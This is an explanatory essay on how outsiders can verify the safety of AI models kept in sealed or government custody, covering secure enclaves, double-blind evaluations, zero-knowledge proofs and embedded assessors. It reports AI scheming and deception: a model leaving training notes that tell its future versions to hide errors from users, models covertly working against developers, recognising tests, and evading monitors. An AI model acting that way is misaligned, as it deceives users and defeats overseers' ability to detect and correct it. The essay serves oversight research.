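The observer learns almost nothing from a year without a reported incident in the sealed facility. It would take nearly 80 such years to provide as much reassurance as one in public. Even that assumes the years are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same office kept hiding the same kind of incident.

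A sealed system may have a clean record because confinement prevented incidents or because secrecy hid them. In the first case the record reflects well on the facility, but in neither case does it show that the model itself is safe.

If the custodian had a duty to report incidents, a year with no reports would be better evidence that the system is safe. The unsafe public system has an incident in 80% of years. If the unsafe sealed system had incidents just as often and the custodian had to publish half of them, 60% of years would still pass without a report, and a year without one would raise the chance that the system is safe to 62%. If the custodian had to publish nine in ten, that chance would rise to 78%, nearly as high as for the public system. The custodian could report incidents without releasing the weights or the work the model was doing.

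Congress may increase oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their plans include such oversight, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Company reports would still leave a gap if agencies could withhold incidents on classified networks.

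What people can infer from silence also depends on what they expect to hear. Developers usually publish a safety report with a major new model, so a missing report looks suspicious, but nobody expects one from a nuclear weapons laboratory. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who, when asked about the AI framework, said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". If officials withhold good and bad news alike, their refusal to publish the framework is not evidence of whether it is good or bad.

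Sometimes officials publish a conclusion without the evidence. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. At the December meeting, the task force and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. To judge such a statement, an outsider has to ask how likely officials would have been to make it if it were false. That depends on their competence and honesty, which no test of the model can measure.

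### The case for and against government custody

Security is the simplest reason to put a government in charge of the most dangerous models. In 2026 the leading developers said they could not stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Governments have long experience of guarding secrets from other states, and they can require security clearances where a company with many foreign employees can't. But a government copy improves security only if it replaces the company's copies. The o3 at Los Alamos is an additional copy, so it gives thieves another target, however well it is guarded. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the June order, under which federal systems would accumulate sensitive details about many companies' models.

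A government with the right laws can also make companies stop work on a dangerous model, while a company that stops its own work can't make its rivals do the same. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in law and technical facts, but complained that the export controls did not follow such a process.

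A government project would also have no customers to win or shareholders to satisfy, which should appeal to the employees who fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. But it would have other reasons to hurry. NSPM-11 is about accelerating the use of AI for national security, and officials who believe China is close behind may be as reluctant as any chief executive to delay a model.

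The main argument against government custody is that it concentrates power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. Such an administration could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's. There is no evidence that either has happened, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided that they must disclose the restriction and courts can review it. But an outsider could not tell whether partners were chosen fairly while both the framework and the list of partners are secret.

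Custody gives a government more power than control over access does. When the administration objected to Anthropic's terms, it had to put pressure on the company, and the public heard about the dispute. A government with its own model could use it for surveillance without asking a supplier, so there might be no dispute to alert the public.

### A secret state project

A government could also train the most advanced models itself. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

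Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He was writing mainly about companies, and expected their leaders to hide their strongest systems while using them to build stronger ones. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether those systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read the reports and make the decisions. If these people were wrong about the systems, hardly anyone could notice, and if they were right, they would have enormous power over everyone else.

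A state project could answer part of this objection by giving clearances to hundreds of safety researchers, including some who opposed the project. That would bring in more expertise, but cleared critics can't publish what worries them, and they may lose their access if they make trouble. Clearances would also do nothing about the concentration of power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a single project in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. They are less sure how it would affect security or the race with China.

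If a government went ahead anyway, it could build in some safeguards from the start. In a 2024 article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed that AI developers disclose the capabilities of models in development, the behaviour they are training for and their arguments that the models are safe, and that the law protect whistleblowers. A state project could adopt much of this without releasing any weights. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest ones, so that no single leader controls them. Sharing access makes a coup harder but gives spies more people to recruit.

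Los Alamos already has outside inspectors for its nuclear hazards. They work for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 and which is independent of the Energy Department. The board publishes its inspectors' regular reports, and the energy secretary has to respond publicly to its formal recommendations, but the board can't close a building. A similar board for AI could question a model on the classified network and publish the faults it found, with the secret details removed. The AI board would need a firm legal right of entry. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order narrowing the nuclear board's access, and Congress later passed a law to reinforce that access.

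## What evidence can leave a sealed facility without giving the model away?

Outsiders can check some of what a model produces in a sealed facility without getting permission to enter. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with a Claude model that the public could not use. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Anyone with the Lean software can repeat the check, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. People only have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to be sure that Lean checked the right claim.

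The proof shows that Alpöge and the model could together solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Outsiders can't tell from it how much of the work the model did, so they have to trust Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". They also can't tell how many other problems the model failed to solve.

No output could prove in the same way that the model will not cause harm. A developer can prove an ability with one example, but to prove safety it would have to cover every situation the model might meet, which is feasible only for very restricted systems, such as one that accepts a form with twenty boxes. Even a flawless essay by Heron on why it would never hurt anyone would not prove that it is safe, because a model that would hurt people could write the same essay.

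Evidence about a sealed model's behaviour has to come from tests and records. Outsiders need some reason to believe reports of those tests and records, and special hardware can provide one.

### How a secure enclave works

A developer usually doesn't want to give a tester the model's weights, and the tester usually doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because they might end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

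A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key. With this key it signs a report, called an attestation, of exactly which program and files the enclave ran. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to the enclave, which outputs the name of the richer one and deletes both balances.

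A test of an AI model takes a few more steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software and on who will receive which results. One of them rents the machine. This lets that party switch the enclave off but gives it no other special power.
2. The machine starts. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key, which it destroys at the end. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
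3. Each side requests an attestation and includes a new random number in the request, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. It checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it and work out what the fingerprints should be.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights in encrypted form and the tester does the same with the questions. The signed report includes the enclave's own public key, so each side knows that only this enclave can decrypt the files.
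5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, which may be a score for both sides or the full answers for the tester alone.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The fifth step is difficult because the code that runs a commercial model may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software first confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not sending a message over the network.

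This is Lampson's confinement problem in both directions, since each side wants to run the other's program without losing its own data. Some leaks are hard to close. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list several kinds of attack on earlier enclaves and warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. Even a perfect enclave depends on the chip's manufacturer keeping its secrets and not colluding with the company that owns the machine.

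### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google announced the first use of this method to protect both a company's real model and a tester's real questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model about a year old, judging by the July 2025 date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). It ran on a machine with a single Nvidia H100 chip.

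MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the safety benchmark AILuminate, supplied reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

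Trask and colleagues found that the procedure worked and that the organisations were willing to trust it with real secrets, but they don't report how Gemini scored.

A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had not required such trust. It used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues timed the process at 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The 2026 team still regards legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, since the enclave slows the computation by less than 5%.

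Trask and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of the pilot. First, Google could not run Gemini on open-source components alone without much extra engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine the hidden parts to approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

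The test also ran on Google's cloud, so Google owned the model, the machines and some code that nobody else could read, and ran the service meant to reassure the testers. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI had to trust it more than the design is meant to require. A custodian could reduce this problem by using someone else's machines. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestations, and neither company had a stake in the model or the test.

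### What a signed score proves

Suppose the agency lets outside testers examine its copy of Heron in an enclave on the classified network. The signed report takes up a few kilobytes, far too little to hold terabytes of weights, so an official can safely carry it out of the building. Anyone can then confirm that a particular program ran a model file with a particular fingerprint and produced a particular result. If people judge the answers afterwards, as AVERI's staff did, the score also depends on their judgement. The same method could let the government run its classified cybersecurity benchmark on a company's model without showing the company the questions.

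A signed score doesn't prove that the test was good. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark doesn't mean that a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. It adds that experts, not real users, wrote the prompts, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. As with the classified benchmark, other researchers can't see the questions and so can't criticise them. The model still reads the questions, so it may recognise that it is being tested.

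The score also doesn't prove that the agency uses the model it submitted. The agency could submit one version for the test and use another in its work. Using attestation in everyday work as well would partly solve this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt are approved. Officials' computers could refuse to connect to any copy of Heron that lacks the approved fingerprint, so the officials would know which model was answering them.

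The public would know less, because a signed report can prove what ran on one machine but can't rule out a secret copy on another. Somebody would have to search the building or account for all the agency's chips to do that.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, could remove the need to trust the hardware. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its secret weights, then attach to each answer a proof that the weights with that fingerprint produced it. The main obstacle is the computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although anyone could check the proof in seconds. At that speed, proving 3,000 test runs one after another would take about a month. Proving has probably become faster since, but the leading models are also much larger. An enclave,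 by comparison, adds only a few per cent to the computing time. The developer also has to see each test question to construct the proof, so this method does not keep the test secret from the developer.

### Sending people in

An enclave can report only what somebody has programmed it to measure. A person inside the company might notice that a team had quietly dropped a test, or that engineers no longer trusted their own monitoring. But readers have to trust that person's judgement, and the custodian usually has some control over what the person can see and publish.

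Anthropic and OpenAI gave their assessors different amounts of access in late 2026. METR's staff at Anthropic have employee-like access, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI divided the work into narrower assignments. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce has its six-week review. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.

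OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of this, and cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

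Access to employees is particularly limited. Von Arx told the US broadcaster NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so somebody with a serious complaint about the company might well say nothing.

The two companies' rules on publication are more alike. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can redact confidential information, and it can also ask for a delay. Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, rule out redacting something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee has said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits those conclusions.

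These terms are good for information that Apollo has seen, but they help less with information that never reaches it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Apollo can tell readers that a redacted page weakened the public case for a finding, but it can't describe the effect of a document it doesn't know about. How much an assessor can see may therefore matter more than how the redaction clause is worded.

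Different contracts also make the reports hard to compare. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, proposes common disclosure principles for all evaluators, partly so that readers can interpret results consistently. At a minimum, each evaluator could list what it asked for and did not get.

### When the best evidence stays inside

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

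Anthropic may well be right about that, because the details that would convince an expert that a company has found a faster way to do research are often the ones a competitor would want to copy. Without those details, readers can't judge the evidence themselves and have to decide whether to trust METR.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that two readers both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that progress has doubled, and both think METR would report a real doubling 90% of the time. If there were no doubling, the first thinks METR would mistakenly report one 15% of the time, and the second thinks 40%. After reading the redacted report, the first reader should put the chance of a doubling at 72% and the second at 49%. Because Anthropic didn't publish the evidence, the readers can argue only about METR's reliability and not about the evidence itself.

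METR gave readers some reason to trust it when it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, since one would not expect that from an assessor under the company's control. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. The finding is alarming for safety but not obviously bad for business, so its publication is weak evidence that Anthropic would allow one that would hurt its business.

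A second outside evaluator could examine the hidden evidence behind METR's report on acceleration and say whether it supports the estimate. METR did similar work in 2025 for Anthropic's pilot risk report. It received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, and its published review commented on Anthropic's decisions about what to remove. If the second evaluator agreed with METR, anyone who doubted the estimate would have to believe that both organisations were mistaken or dishonest, which is less likely than one being so, provided that the company doesn't choose both of them.

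Another option is to delay releasing the evidence, since research methods lose their commercial value with time. Anthropic and METR could also agree on a program that calculates the rate of progress from internal records, run it in an enclave, and publish the signed result without the records. That would prove that the calculation was done as agreed, but somebody inside would still have to check that Anthropic had supplied all the relevant records.

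### From access to evidence

More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's audit scheme, in which levels of assurance rise with both access and the thoroughness of the assessment. Access is easier to announce than thoroughness. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that evaluators' access leads to useful results.

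The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was limited partly by the time researchers had to read the material they were given. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, though they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 on site for that team.

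Apollo also has a plan for using the time. Instead of asking in general whether OpenAI's models are safe, it will test four claims, quoted by thezvi:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, which here means covertly working against their developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

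Stating claims in advance makes it possible to say what would count against them. A single training exercise in which a model earned a higher reward by deceiving its overseers would undermine the first claim. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, which is the kind of event Apollo might look for. To test the fourth claim, researchers could insert known examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch.

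The claims are not independent, however. If the monitors miss most subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak support for the third claim, because attempts may have gone unnoticed. The second claim has the familiar problem that a model may recognise a test. The first is the most valuable addition, because it concerns how the model came to be as it is, which outsiders can't investigate by only querying the finished model.

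Apollo Research argues that such studies of training should be routine. It thinks tests of the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A study of the whole training run can also cover intermediate versions, the rewards, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs.

METR took a similar approach in July 2026, when it set out the questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer and the access that answering them might require. Starting with the question makes it easier to notice when an agreement doesn't provide enough access to answer it. It also gives a custodian less room to offer a lot of irrelevant material.

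A government could use the same approach for a classified model. The agency might claim that Heron has never tried to disable its monitoring and that the monitors would have caught an attempt. Cleared assessors could test both claims and publish a verdict on each without revealing any cables. Readers would still have to trust the assessors, but they would know exactly what the assessors had agreed to check.

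What an observer must take on trust depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence that leaves the facility | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof in Lean | That the theorem is true | How much of the work the model did, and how often it failed at other problems |
| A test score signed by an enclave | Which files and program produced the result | The chip's manufacturer, the quality of the test, any human scoring, and that the custodian really uses this model |
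| Attestation during everyday use | Which version is running on a particular machine | The chip's manufacturer, and that no other version is running elsewhere |
| A zero-knowledge proof | That weights with a published fingerprint produced a given answer | That the custodian uses those weights, and that the question was worth asking |
| An embedded assessor's report with its evidence | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion | That the assessor saw everything relevant and described it accurately |
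| An embedded assessor's report with the main evidence redacted | Whether the reasoning is plausible | The assessor's competence and honesty, and the custodian's reasons for the redactions |
| The custodian's own statement | Whether it fits with other public information | Nearly everything else |
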